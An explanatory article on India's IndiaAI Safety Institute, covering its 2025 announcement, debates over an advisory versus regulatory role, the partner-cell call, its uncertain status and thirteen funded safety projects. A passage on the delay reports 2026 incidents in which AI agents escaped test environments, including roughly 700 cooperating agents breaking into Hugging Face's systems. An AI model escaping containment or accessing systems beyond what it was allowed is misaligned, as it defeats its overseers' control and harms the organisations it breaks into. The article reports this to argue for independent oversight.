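# The IndiaAI Safety Institute: design, mandate and funded projects

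## What the government announced in January 2025

The IndiaAI Safety Institute is India's project to create a state-backed body that studies the risks of artificial intelligence. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Minister of Electronics and Information Technology, announced it in New Delhi on 30 January 2025. His ministry, known as MeitY, planned a hub inside an existing government programme rather than a central laboratory, with universities, research bodies and companies carrying out the projects. It is unclear how much of this plan has been carried out. In May 2025 officials described the institute as established, but in October 2026 they still spoke of its formal constitution as a future step.

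MeitY announced the institute alongside several other initiatives that day. *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (MeitY, 2025) also lists an offer of more than 18,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI models), a call for proposals to build Indian foundation models (large general-purpose systems that developers adapt to many tasks), and funding for 18 AI applications in fields such as agriculture. The ministry's longer release, *With robust and high end Common computing facility in place* (MeitY, 2025), covers the GPUs first. It puts the total at 18,693, with about 10,000 already available, at under ₹100 an hour after a subsidy. The ministry's breakdown by chip type adds up to 21,576, so the total is best read as approximate. Asked about the Chinese developer DeepSeek, Vaishnaw told reporters that India could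 host its open-source model on Indian servers after security checks. The Week (2025) led with the promised Indian model and gave the institute one sentence and a copy of the ministry's social media post.

### AI safety institutes and the IndiaAI Mission

AI safety institutes test AI models for risk and develop the science of measuring that risk, according to *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), an opinion piece in the Hindustan Times. The idea dates from the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), an essay by Mohanty and Bharadwaj for the think tank Carnegie India, recounts that companies had until then only briefed officials on the dangers of their most capable models. At the summit, the companies present agreed to independent testing, and Britain launched an institute to do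 it. The United States, Japan, Singapore, Canada and the European Union soon followed. Some of these bodies were new, but others already existed, such as the university centre that Singapore designated as its institute. Their powers also differ. The EU's AI Office can enforce the AI Act, while the British institute has no regulatory powers.

The IndiaAI Mission is the national AI programme that the Indian Cabinet approved on 7 March 2024. It has a budget of ₹10,371.92 crore (a crore is ten million) over five years, and a division of the Digital India Corporation, which sits under MeitY, runs it. The programme has seven parts, called pillars. In December 2024 the ministry gave Parliament the sum for each, in MeitY's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024):

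| Pillar | What it pays for | Allocation (₹ crore) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | 10,000 or more GPUs for startups and researchers | 4,563.36 |
| Innovation Centre | Indian foundation models | 1,971.37 |
| Startup Financing | Capital for AI startups | 1,942.50 |
| FutureSkills | University courses and data labs | 882.94 |
| Application Development Initiative | AI applications for public problems | 689.05 |
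| Datasets Platform | Access to non-personal data | 199.55 |
| Safe and Trusted AI | Safety tools, checklists and guidelines | 20.46 |
| Overheads and contingency | Running costs | 102.69 |

Safe and Trusted AI, the pillar to which the institute belongs, gets about 0.2 per cent of the IndiaAI mission's budget, a fifth of what the mission sets aside for overheads. According to PMIndia's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem*, the pillar's purpose is to carry out "Responsible AI" projects: tools and frameworks made in India, checklists for developers to assess their own work, and guidelines. That description does not mention an institute, an idea that came later.

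### The consultation of October 2024

Mohanty and Bharadwaj made an early case for an Indian AI safety institute in June 2024. India had signed the Bletchley declaration and joined the ministerial statement at the next summit, in Seoul, and they thought an institute would keep the country involved in international discussions of AI safety. They also expected companies to support the idea, because a country that could test AI systems would have less need for burdensome regulation.

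Three months later, their colleague Rudra Chaudhuri reported more divided opinion in his essay *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes* (2024). Supporters told him that an Indian institute could speak for poorer countries when global norms were set, and could supply testing skills that the government lacked. Sceptics in industry and government feared it would add another bureaucracy to a field where several ministries already had views on AI regulation. Some asked whether India was considering the idea only because the West wanted it to. Chaudhuri attributed much of this scepticism to a belief that such institutes exist to make rules, which was not true of the British one. He suggested leaving rules to the ministries and building something that was "both a physical location and a series of connections" to groups already at work. He thought it did not even have to be called an institute. The ministry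 announced something similar four months later.

Abhishek Singh, the official in charge of the IndiaAI Mission, chaired MeitY's consultation on 7 October 2024. *BSA Provides Guidance on India AI Safety Institute* (Sanzgiri, 2024) lists the stakeholders to whom the ministry sent questions. They included Meta, Google, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI, several industry associations and policy consultancies, several Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), and two civil society organisations, Access Now and the Digital Empowerment Foundation. According to six people who spoke to the Hindustan Times, officials said at the meeting that the institute would help set standards and guidelines without acting as a regulator or stifling innovation. Odisha Bytes summarised the newspaper's report in *Indian Govt Mulls Setting Up An Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024).

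The ministry's questions fell into two groups. The first was about the institute's focus: its objectives, structure and partners, and how it could develop safety tools suited to India. The second was about how it could form partnerships and win support. Neither group included a question about legal powers, so the ministry seems to have settled that point beforehand.

The Digital Empowerment Foundation, a Delhi non-profit that works with marginalised communities, took part in the consultation on the institute. It worried less about the security of AI systems than about bad decisions by systems whose training data had gaps. Its *Inputs for the Discussion towards AI Safety Institute’s Stakeholder Consultation* (2024) asked for at least 20 per cent of the institute's seats to go to civil society, a way to handle grievances, and regular third-party testing schemes for Indian and foreign systems.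 It also proposed that every new AI product have its own safety committee, which would have to clear the product before it went into use. Each committee would include an outside member from a database kept by the institute. This comes close to a licensing system, although the committees would hold the veto, not the institute.

The Dialogue, a Delhi think tank that had also received the questions, favoured a gentler approach. Its programme manager, Sahiba (2024), argued in *India's AI Safety Institute* for a body that would test systems, set standards and advise policymakers and companies, with attention to how hospitals, banks and logistics firms use AI. She also called for good funding and first-rate researchers. She recommended a hub-and-spoke structure, in which a central office sets the agenda and partner institutions carry out the work. The partners would include civil society organisations,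 startups, large companies, universities and government bodies.

### Adviser or regulator

The law firm Ikigai Law convened more than 20 people from industry, government, embassies, universities and civil society to discuss the institute. According to the firm's account, *India's AI Safety Institute* (2025), they agreed that it should not have regulatory powers like those of the EU's AI Office. Instead, it should support any existing regulation by doing research, writing guidance on testing and promoting voluntary standards. The main reason was trust, as some participants thought companies would talk more openly to a body with a clearly separate, advisory role. Participants also wanted the institute to encourage innovation. Because Ikigai Law advises technology companies and convened the group itself, the consensus is weaker evidence of Indian opinion than the mixed guest list suggests. But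 the argument about trust is reasonable, since an institute that cannot compel disclosure depends on developers' goodwill, and they may be slow to show their weaknesses to a body that can fine them.

In a separate paper on self-regulation, Mohanty gave the institute a supporting role in which it would guide industry's own efforts, develop benchmarks and promote the use of safety tools. He conceded that nobody can enforce a voluntary code in court, and suggested softer pressures such as transparency reports, self-certification and voluntary audits.

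Sriya Sridhar, a legal academic in Chennai, thought this was not nearly enough. She argued in *AI Safety Institutes Crop Up Around the World* (Sridhar, 2024) that if the institute's standards are not binding, each company can decide whether to follow them, which amounts to self-regulation. Companies do not answer to the public, so decisions about AI in healthcare, credit and policing would escape democratic scrutiny. She pointed to India's light-touch approach to data protection, under which personal information has repeatedly leaked. The EU's AI Office does much the same research and guidance work as the other institutes, but it can also investigate breaches of the AI Act, demand information from developers, review models and impose sanctions.

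Her best point is that India had no regulator pursuing companies over harms from AI, as the Federal Trade Commission was already doing in the United States. The American institute was voluntary too, but an advisory institute in India would be the only body guiding the field, probably for some time.

Sridhar and Chaudhuri disagree less than it appears, because both could accept an advisory institute if binding rules came from elsewhere. Sridhar accepted that an institute could usefully supplement regulators with real power. Chaudhuri wanted the institute kept well away from regulation, but assumed that ministries would do the regulating. It is still unclear whether binding rules will come. In October 2026, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month (Hindustan Times, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month*, 2026). By early December the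 paper was late, and the ministry blamed developments in advanced AI models (Hindustan Times, *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*, 2026).

Before the launch, Derek O'Brien, a member of the upper house, asked in Parliament whether the government saw the institute "as an advisor and not a regulator", and whether it had settled how to choose the institute's members. The junior minister, Jitin Prasada, replied on 20 December 2024 in MeitY's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). He took all the parts of the question together and wrote at length about India's place in international AI rankings, the progress of each pillar and 27 planned data labs. Only his closing paragraph covered the institute. It reported that the government had held a consultation on the institute's "framework, scope, and operational model", but answered neither question.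 The reply also left out what officials had told companies in October.

### The text of the announcement

The January releases describe the institute in one paragraph, which IndiaAI reprinted a day later in *India Takes the Lead* (2025), adding nothing of substance. The paragraph is entirely in the future tense. The institute "will work with" universities, startups, industry and government departments, and "will be set up" on a hub-and-spoke model.

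The institute's stated task is "to address AI risks & Safety Challenges", but the ministry did not name any specific risks. The closest it came was the list of themes that followed for a new round of research funding: watermarking and labelling of AI content, ethical frameworks, risk assessment, stress-testing tools and deepfake detection. Eight projects from an earlier round covered topics such as bias and privacy. Most of these themes and projects concern harm from AI systems already in ordinary use. The announcement does not mention the dangers of the most capable models, which were the reason for the Bletchley summit.

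The ministry was more definite about where the research should start. The institute would do "indigenous" research on Indian datasets, fitted to the country's "social, economic, cultural, and linguistic diversity". This approach is technically sound because a model that behaves well in English may behave badly in Marathi, and a bias test written around American social categories can miss caste. Participants in Ikigai Law's roundtable had asked for benchmarks that accounted for India's many languages. Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026) reported that Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, was still pointing to a lack of Indian benchmarks in October 2026.

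The IndiaAI Mission would "incubate" the institute, meaning that the institute would start inside the programme and not as a separate organisation. This saves time, but the mission is temporary. The ministry had told Parliament that the mission would run for five years, and it mentioned a four-year sunset clause in the MeitY release. It did not explain what would happen to the institute afterwards.

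Under the hub-and-spoke model, research institutions and private partners would join the hub and take up projects under the Safe and Trusted AI pillar. The ministry did not include civil society among the partners, despite requests to do so the previous autumn. It is also not obvious what the institute would add to the pillar, which was already funding projects at universities and companies. The government had given Parliament the full list of the first eight in December. On this description, the institute could be little more than a new name for existing work. The plan for recruiting partners, which came later in 2025, was supposed to define the institute more clearly.

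Vaishnaw also promised a "techno-legal approach", another term he did not define. In Indian policy the phrase usually refers to the country's public digital systems. Chaudhuri explains that engineers build principles such as privacy into the software of these systems instead of leaving them to regulation. The same approach to AI would favour tools like watermarks and deepfake detectors over legal duties, and the funding themes fit that reading.

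### What the ministry left out

The institute had no budget of its own. Security Today, in *Indian Govt to launch National AI Safety Institute soon*, reported that the ministry had met to work out the institute's objectives and budget, among other things, but no figure appeared in January. The only published ceiling on its spending was the ₹20.46 crore for the whole pillar, which also had to cover the research projects. The same MeitY release listed the lowest rental price for thirty categories of AI chip, but not a budget for the institute.

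The government did not name a director in the announcement, and the officials who stood beside Vaishnaw, including Singh and the mission's chief operating officer, Kavita Bhatia, already had other jobs. It also gave no staff numbers or opening date. It cited no law or government order as the institute's legal basis and did not say whether the institute would ever become a separate legal entity.

The ministry also claimed no power to examine companies' models before or after release, and it announced no agreement with any developer. The British institute had no regulatory authority either, but with developers' cooperation it had tested five models by the middle of 2024. In its post that day, the ministry described the Indian institute's purpose as enabling "researchers, developers & other stakeholders" to build safety tools, and did not mention checking models. The *India AI Governance Guidelines*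 (2025), a non-binding national framework, assigned "technical validation" to the institute in November of that year.

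## How the partner network was meant to work, and what exists

IndiaAI began recruiting partners for the institute on 9 May 2025, a little over three months after the announcement. IndiaAI published a call for expressions of interest with a deadline of 9 June, which it later extended to 9 July. The call made the institute responsible for protecting Indian citizens "from any harm from the use of AI". The mandate that follows is more modest and has four parts:

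- research and development on Indian tools, benchmarks and measurement systems to reduce AI risks
- frameworks, guidelines and protocols for governing AI in India
- training and awareness programmes
- preparing India for "next-generation AI systems"

None of these gives the institute power over companies. Only the last clearly relates to the most capable models, and IndiaAI did not explain what preparing for them would involve.

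### Partners and Cells

Each partner was to set up an IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell, a dedicated in-house team that would do the work the institute assigned. IndiaAI called the Cells the institute's "decentralised capacity".

Applicants had to state which areas they could help with. fundsforNGOs, a website that reposted the call with more of its detail, lists seven: safety research, legal and ethical frameworks, data standards, capacity building, product development, testing and evaluation, and AI metrology (the science of measuring how AI systems behave). The hub would then divide the work according to each partner's expertise, the areas it had offered, its detailed proposals, the make-up of its Cell and the institute's own work plan. For example, a university with a strong speech laboratory might offer to test voice assistants, but would get that task only if it fitted the plan. IndiaAI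 also expected each partner's tasks to change as needs changed.

This partly explains what the institute would add to the Safe and Trusted AI pillar. The pillar's research grants fund projects that teams propose. Partners would instead take on assignments from the hub, so it could direct several organisations to one problem or move them to a new one.

Universities, research institutes, government agencies, startups and other companies could apply. So could trusts and registered societies, the legal forms that many Indian non-profits take, although the ministry had left civil society out of its January announcement. The Digital Empowerment Foundation had wanted places reserved for civil society, but IndiaAI did not reserve any. According to fundsforNGOs, applicants had to be at least 51 per cent owned by Indian citizens or people of Indian origin, and could not be subsidiaries of foreign corporations.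 That excluded the Indian subsidiaries of Google, Microsoft and Meta, three companies the ministry had consulted in 2024. The network would lose their experience with advanced models, but it would be more independent if it ever had to test their products.

### Staff and money

IndiaAI put the staffing and cost terms in a separate guidelines document, and Kumar reported the main ones in *India Opens Call for Partners to Build Safe & Trusted AI Ecosystem*. Each Cell needed a leader with more than ten years' experience in AI and at least three technical staff, one of whom would work at MeitY in New Delhi. The partner had to pay at least half of the total project cost from its own resources. It could not use IndiaAI's money to buy hardware, and there were limits on overheads and travel.

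Kumar's article is promotional, and it describes the institute as a hub for "regulation", which officials had ruled out. But the deadline, page limit and rule on joint applications he gives match the other accounts of the call, so he probably has the terms right too.

Suppose a Cell costs ₹1 crore a year: ₹60 lakh for salaries, ₹25 lakh for computers and ₹15 lakh for everything else (a lakh is 100,000 and a crore is 100 lakh). Under the cost rule, IndiaAI would pay at most ₹50 lakh, none of it for computers. The partner would pay for all the computers and at least ₹25 lakh of the remaining costs. If the computers instead cost ₹70 lakh, leaving ₹30 lakh for salaries and everything else, IndiaAI could pay no more than ₹30 lakh, and the partner's share would rise to at least 70 per cent. The rule therefore favours organisations that already own computers.

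Universities are in the best position to join, because they often have laboratories and their senior professors may already have the required experience. Joining might cost a university little extra if IndiaAI counts existing salaries towards the university's half, but the university in this example would have to find ₹50 lakh a year if IndiaAI requires new money. Kumar does not report which IndiaAI intended.

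A startup would find the terms harder. Kumar suggests that it would gain credibility and contacts in government, but it would have to give up a senior specialist and a lot of cash for work the hub chooses and that may never earn anything. Civil society groups would probably struggle most. Many depend on grants tied to particular projects, and few employ three technical staff. Their most realistic route would be a joint application with a university, which IndiaAI encouraged. The groups most likely to speak for people harmed by AI systems could therefore take part but would rarely lead a Cell.

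At ₹50 lakh per Cell each year, ten Cells would cost the government ₹20 crore over four years. That is almost all of the ₹20.46 crore allocated to the pillar, which also has to pay for research grants. A large network would need more money or much smaller Cells.

The rule that each partner post one person to MeitY may have been a way to staff the hub. IndiaAI mentioned no hub staff in the call and directed applicants' questions to a ministry email address. Ten partners would have brought ten technical people to New Delhi. If that was the purpose, the partners, which depended on the hub for their work, were also meant to supply its staff.

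IndiaAI does not appear to have announced any selected partners in the nearly seventeen months since the extended deadline. It may have chosen some privately, but an institute that wants companies and regulators to use its standards has little reason to keep its partners secret. In *Technology Law Policy 2026*, the law firm Nishith Desai Associates uses the present tense to describe partners setting up Cells, but it also expects the institute to "move beyond planning" during 2026.

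### The institute's place in the governance guidelines

In July 2025, the month the call closed, MeitY appointed a committee to draft a national framework for AI governance. The government released the framework, the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, on 5 November (Press Information Bureau, 2025). The guidelines treat the institute as one of three central bodies.

An AI Governance Group would coordinate policy across ministries and regulators, with advice from a Technology and Policy Expert Committee. The institute would do the technical work. According to a government summary of the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, it would carry out research, draft standards, develop tests and benchmarks, give technical guidance to regulators and industry, and work with Indian and international standards bodies.

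Enforcement would stay with existing regulators. For example, if a bank's AI model unfairly rejected loan applicants from one caste, the institute could develop the test that exposed the problem, but the Reserve Bank of India, which supervises banks, would have to act. If insurers used similar models, the AI Governance Group could bring their regulator into the discussion.

The action plan in the Guidelines has three stages. In the short term, the government would set up the governance bodies and develop a way to assess AI risks in India. Medium-term steps include common standards for content authentication and fairness, a national database of AI incidents, and trials of regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under supervision. The committee made the institute responsible for drafting standards, so a long delay in setting it up could hold back the second stage too.

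The government moved faster on the coordinating group. *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reports that it had formed an Artificial Intelligence Governance and Economic Group by April 2026. This appears to be the AI Governance Group under a broader name, since a Technology and Policy Expert Committee, with members from the IITs and industry, advises it.

Senior officials told Aryan that the group would push for a single legal framework covering every AI company operating in India, including developers of language models and chatbots. It would also steer most funding towards a few uses in healthcare, agriculture and education, with measurable results expected in 12 to 18 months, and plan retraining for workers whose jobs AI might replace. The expert committee could take over some of the advisory work planned for the institute under the Guidelines. However, its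 members presumably have main jobs elsewhere, though Aryan does not describe their hours, and a part-time committee would be a poor substitute for a testing laboratory.

### Has the government set up the institute?

Official statements from 2025 describe the institute as already existing. IndiaAI wrote in its May call that the institute "has been established". S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at MeitY, wrote in the foreword to the November Guidelines that the IndiaAI Mission "has instituted" it. The Guidelines' executive summary recommended that the institute "should be resourced", which also suggests that it existed but lacked the means to do its job.

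Vaishnaw described the institute differently at an event before the India AI Impact Summit of February 2026. He was helping to launch two reports by NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, according to Zee Business' *India to take techno-legal path on AI, prioritise innovation over regulation*. Outlook Business' *India Bets on Innovation Over Regulation in AI* quotes him as calling the institute "a virtual network of institutions, each working on solving a specific problem". His example was IIT Jodhpur's work on detecting deepfakes.

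In 2026, officials began to describe the institute as unfinished. The government's summary of the Guidelines, dated 15 February, lists it among the "new national institutions" that the Guidelines recommend establishing. Two days later, Prime Minister Narendra Modi included "establishing" the institute among India's measures against the misuse of AI, according to Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Safety Institute is dedicated mechanism for ethical, safe, and responsible deployment* (2026). On 29 July, the news agency ANI's *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026) reported on a written reply by Jitin Prasada, the junior minister, to the lower house of Parliament, and said the institute "is being established".

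Sudeep Shrivastava, by then the mission's chief operating officer, gave the clearest statement on the institute's status at an industry conference in New Delhi on 7 October 2026. He said the mission had 13 projects under the Safe and Trusted AI pillar and planned to add more after the "formal constitution" of the institute, Business Standard reported. This appears to be the latest official statement on the institute's status as of early December.

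Of these statements, the February summary is the weakest evidence. It describes a document from the previous November whose foreword treats the institute as existing, and the summary itself later recommends only that the government give the institute adequate resources. Modi's wording could describe either a completed step or one in progress. Shrivastava's remark is stronger evidence because he helps run the programme that is supposed to house the institute, and he had no obvious reason to understate its progress. The newspaper paraphrased him, so the exact words may not be his, but they agree with what ANI reported from Parliament in July.

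The confusion also appears in the press. Two weeks before Shrivastava spoke, Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) reported that the government had already established the institute.

The most likely explanation is that officials have used the same name for an activity of the IndiaAI Mission and for a formal organisation. The activity has existed since 2025, with a mandate, a call for partners and, in Vaishnaw's loose sense, a network of researchers working on grants. There does not yet seem to be an organisation with appointed leaders, staff and functioning Cells. No official has explained how it will be formally constituted. This probably means a government order that names its members and sets out their tasks, much as the ministry gave the drafting committee its terms of reference in 2025.

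### The dispute over the delay

The delay drew more attention after several incidents in summer 2026 in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human help, broke out of their test environments. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts much of the world's open AI research. *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* (Ravindran and Joshi, 2026) says that about 700 agents cooperated in the break-in, which took around five days. OpenAI needed about two months and Hugging Face's own disclosure to fully understand what had happened.

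Ravindran and Joshi concluded that developers cannot be the only ones watching their systems. They praised India's guidelines but argued that the country still needed "an operational layer of experts" who would measure, monitor and inspect AI systems full-time. The institute was supposed to do much of this work, although its mandate does not include a right to inspect anything.

On 1 October, an opinion piece in the Hindustan Times called for an Indian institute "urgently". It argued that if India waits, other countries will define what AI safety means for the developing world, and India will have to accept their definitions. The headline implies that India does not yet have the institute, 20 months after Vaishnaw announced it. The concern is reasonable, since India wanted the institute partly to shape international norms, and influencing a testing standard is harder without researchers who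 can test models.

MeitY has instead stressed applications. On 21 September, ministry sources told the Press Trust of India that the country had no reason to slow its AI work because it was building applications for its own people. "We are not at the frontier end of it," they said, according to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026). They added that cybersecurity rules, which the ministry was tightening, already required companies to report incidents involving rogue agents. Analysts who spoke to the broadcaster CNA for *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) similarly described wider adoption, and managing its consequences, as India's more immediate concern.

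This is a sensible answer to whether India should pause its research, the question the ministry sources faced, but it does not explain why the institute is taking so long. The institute's mandate largely covers AI systems in ordinary use, so a country that concentrates on applications needs it more. Foreign models also carry risks for the people who use them. The lawyer Prashant Mali told Chatterjee (2026), in *AI Is Moving From Chatbots To Agents*, that India may not build frontier models but "can certainly become the victim of one".

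Two people in the industry disagreed about regulation in September, but both wanted more testing. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, who has a commercial interest in testing as chief technology officer of the testing company AiEnsured, told Business Standard that India needed an independent regulator that could demand tests of high-risk and frontier systems and delay their release. Like the ministry, he wanted testing to take account of Indian conditions.

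Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs the company TalentiFi-X, opposed a blanket law because most Indian companies use models that others have built. He preferred binding rules only where AI affects decisions such as hiring, credit and insurance, at least until an Indian laboratory trains a model at frontier scale. But he thought the immediate priority was being able to test systems independently. An advisory institute could meet that need without settling the disagreement over regulation.

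Shrivastava sounded more worried at the October conference than the ministry had in its September statement. He cited the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's restricted Mythos model, and said there was a dire need for proper regulation and guardrails. None of the official statements gives a reason for the delay in setting up the institute.

The Guidelines concluded in November 2025 that India did not need a separate AI law for the time being, and under them the institute would advise existing regulators. But on 9 July 2026, Krishnan said the government would begin drafting AI regulation, as IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (2026) reported. A new law could give the institute a legal basis and a right to test models, or it could assign the institute's tasks to another body. The ministry may prefer to settle this before it constitutes the institute, although it has not said so. The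 consultation paper on AI regulation, which might have shown the ministry's thinking, is overdue.

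## The thirteen funded projects

IndiaAI has funded thirteen research projects on AI safety in two rounds. Officials count all of them under the IndiaAI Mission's Safe and Trusted AI pillar, but the first eight came from a call that closed a month before the Cabinet approved the mission. MeitY opened that call, the *Call for Expression of Interest on Responsible AI*, on 22 December 2023 under an earlier scheme, the National Program on Artificial Intelligence, and closed it on 4 February 2024. The ministry listed ten themes and planned to fund ten projects of up to two years each.

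The IndiaAI Mission received more than 2,000 proposals. It chose eight, each on a different theme, according to News On AIR's *IndiaAI Mission Selects Eight Responsible AI Projects* (2024). The selection came in October 2024, over three months before Vaishnaw announced the institute.

The second call, issued on 10 December 2024, also came before the announcement, but the ministry did not name the winners until October 2025. It chose five from more than 400 proposals, according to the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025). Three of the five projects detect deepfakes. IndiaAI had also asked for watermarking tools, but none of the winners is building one.

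The table draws on that release and on the Press Information Bureau's list of the first eight projects. TEC is the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, which writes India's telecom standards.

| Institution | Problem | Intended output |
|---|---|---|
| **First round, 2024** | | |
| IIT Jodhpur | Generative models retain unwanted knowledge | A method for targeted unlearning in open-source models |
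| IIT Roorkee | Biased training data | A method for generating synthetic data, and a framework for reducing bias during training |
| National Institute of Technology Raipur | Bias in medical AI | Fairer algorithms for image analysis and diagnosis |
| DIAT Pune and Mindgraph Technology | Security AI that nobody can interpret | Explainable, privacy-preserving models that analyse activity in crowds |
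| IIT Delhi, IIIT Delhi, IIT Dharwad and TEC | Attacks on models trained across many separate datasets | Robust algorithms for this kind of training |
| IIIT Delhi and TEC | Unfair AI decisions | A three-step fairness certification process |
| CivicDataLab | Citizens have little say in automated decisions | ParakhAI, an open-source auditing toolkit |
| Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham and TEC | Gaps in governance tests for language models | Track-LLM, a testing framework for models in use |
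| **Second round, 2025** | | |
| IIT Jodhpur and IIT Madras | Deepfakes | Saakshya, a framework for detection and governance |
| IIT Mandi and Himachal Pradesh's Directorate of Forensic Services | Deepfakes and forged signatures | AI Vishleshak, a set of explainable detectors that resist attack |
| IIT Kharagpur | Cloned voices | A real-time voice deepfake detector |
| Digital Futures Lab and Karya | Gender bias in farming chatbots | Public benchmarks |
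| Globals ITES and IIIT Dharwad | Security holes in generative AI | Anvil, a penetration testing tool |

### Making an image generator forget

IIT Jodhpur's first project is on machine unlearning, the removal of chosen data's influence or chosen knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. For example, a developer might want to stop an image generator from producing nudity. Unlearning is difficult because related concepts overlap inside the model, so removing golden retrievers may also make it worse at drawing other dogs.

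Thakral, Glaser and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models*, proposed a method called FADE to prevent this. Three of the five researchers, including Vatsa, work at IIT Jodhpur, and the team acknowledges support from the IndiaAI Mission. Their aim has two parts. For any prompt x:

- P_new(target | x) → 0
- P_new(neighbour | x) ≈ P_old(neighbour | x)

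The first line means that the new model should almost never draw the target. The second means that it should draw closely related concepts as reliably as the old model did. It should also draw unrelated concepts as reliably as before.

FADE first finds the target concept's neighbours. The original model generates a batch of images of each concept, and a second model turns each image into a list of numbers. FADE averages these lists for each concept and picks the concepts whose averages are most similar to the target's. The main experiments used five neighbours per target.

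The next step is training. This type of image generator starts from random noise and removes it bit by bit, using the prompt as a guide, so a change in the noise it predicts changes the picture. FADE leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones to minimise a sum of three penalties:

total loss = a × erasing loss + b × guidance loss + c × adjacency loss

To make the model forget the target, the erasing loss pushes its prediction for the target away from the old one and towards those for neighbouring concepts, while the guidance loss pulls it towards a neutral "null" concept. The adjacency loss helps preserve the neighbours by penalising changes to the model's predictions for them. The developer sets a, b and c to decide how much each loss counts. Unlearning in language models usually involves the same trade-off, which *DiscoGen* (2026) describes as one between a "forget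 set" and a "retain set".

The team used image classifiers to measure how completely the target had been erased (erasing accuracy, E) and how often its neighbours were still recognisable (adjacency accuracy, A). They combined the two in a harmonic mean, 2EA/(E + A), which is low if either part is low. Receler, a competing method, erased the Welsh springer spaniel completely but scored only 2.4 per cent on its neighbours. An ordinary average would give it 51 per cent, but its harmonic mean is below 5 per cent.

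FADE scored between 94.6 and 98.6 on nine targets: three dog breeds, three flowers and three birds. None of the six competing methods scored above 82.8 on any of them. In a separate test on prompts that tend to produce nudity, a detector found 88 per cent fewer exposed body parts when FADE was used.

FADE scored lower when people judged the images than it did on the automatic tests. With 40 volunteers judging 81 images each, its combined score was 59.5, still ahead of the next best method at 49.4. Some of the drop may be because laypeople find it hard to tell spaniels apart. But the team had tuned the classifiers on images from the same generator, which may have inflated the automatic scores.

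The team also removed the penalties one at a time, using the Welsh springer spaniel as the target. Without the adjacency loss, the combined score fell from 96 to 39. Adjacency accuracy fell only from 93 to 80, while erasing accuracy fell from nearly 100 to 25. The penalty meant to preserve the neighbours therefore appears to have also been needed for the forgetting, though Thakral and colleagues cite the result as evidence that it protects the neighbours. The experiments used Stable Diffusion v1.4, a generator from 2022, so they are weak evidence of how well FADE would work on current models.

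### Certifying fairness

IIIT Delhi and TEC are building software to apply the national standard that TEC published in 2023 for assessing and rating the fairness of AI systems. Companies had few practical tools for following the standard. *Nishpaksh* (Hindi for "impartial"), by Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal (2026), presents one such tool, funded by IndiaAI.

The user first answers a questionnaire about the risk of bias in seven areas, from the training data to human oversight. The user then chooses fairness metrics and the largest acceptable gap between groups, depending on the sector. Finally, the tool measures the gaps on real data and writes a report for certification.

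Suppose a bank wants to certify a model that approves loans, and 1,000 people from each of two communities apply. These numbers are invented:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approved | 600 | 420 |
| Would repay | 700 | 500 |
| Would repay and approved | 560 | 390 |

The model approves 60 per cent of group A and 42 per cent of group B. The difference in approval rates, called the statistical parity difference, is 0.18. If the bank chose a limit of 0.10 in the second step, the model fails.

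But the bank could have chosen the equal opportunity difference, which counts only the applicants who would repay. The model approves 560 of 700 of these applicants in group A (80 per cent) and 390 of 500 in group B (78 per cent). The gap is 0.02, so the same model passes. Because the choice of metric can decide the result, an auditor should check the reasons for that choice as carefully as the final score. In practice, the bank would also have to estimate how many of the people it rejected would have repaid.

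Prakash and colleagues tested the tool on COMPAS, an American dataset about whether defendants reoffend. They trained three simple models: a "fair" baseline with fairness constraints, one that used race without constraints, and one that used gender without constraints. They report that the baseline came closest to equal treatment, but their published figures contradict this. The race model has a smaller gap than the baseline on all five metrics, including statistical parity difference, where it has 0.106 and the baseline has 0.187. For every model, two of the metrics also have values of identical size, although by the paper's own formulas one should be at least double the other. The cause may be a mistake in the table.

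The problem matters because the tool's overall Bias Index measures how far a model's metrics are from the baseline's, not from zero. Applied to the five published metrics, the formula gives the race model a Bias Index of about 0.20, where 0 is best, even though that model treats the groups more equally than the baseline. A certificate based on this index would be no more reliable than the baseline used to calculate it.

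The COMPAS test also doesn't cover caste or region, the Indian categories the team gives as a reason for having an Indian tool. The code is public, but IIIT Delhi says the tool so far handles only models that work on tables of data. It could assess a loan model but not a chatbot.

### Detecting deepfakes

Saakshya ("evidence") is a joint project of IIT Jodhpur and IIT Madras. Its full title describes it as a "multi-agent, RAG-enhanced" framework. The team does not appear to have published a paper or any results, so the framework's exact design is unknown, but similar detectors show what these terms usually mean.

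A multi-agent detector divides the work among several AI components. In *Multi-Agent Forensic Reasoning for Generalizable Deepfake Video Detection* (2026), four agents each examine a video from a different forensic angle and record what they observe. A judge then weighs their evidence and reaches a verdict. In Saakshya, one agent might compare lip movements with the sound while another looks for blurred edges around the face. A record of each agent's findings would be more useful to the police than a probability alone.

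In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection of documents or examples and adds what it finds to the model's input before the model answers. *Adaptive Meta-Learning for Robust Deepfake Detection* combines RAG with several agents to help a detector adapt to new kinds of forgery. This lets engineers add examples of a new forgery technique to the collection without retraining the whole detector. The "governance" in Saakshya's title may mean that it will also look up laws or platform rules, but that is a guess.

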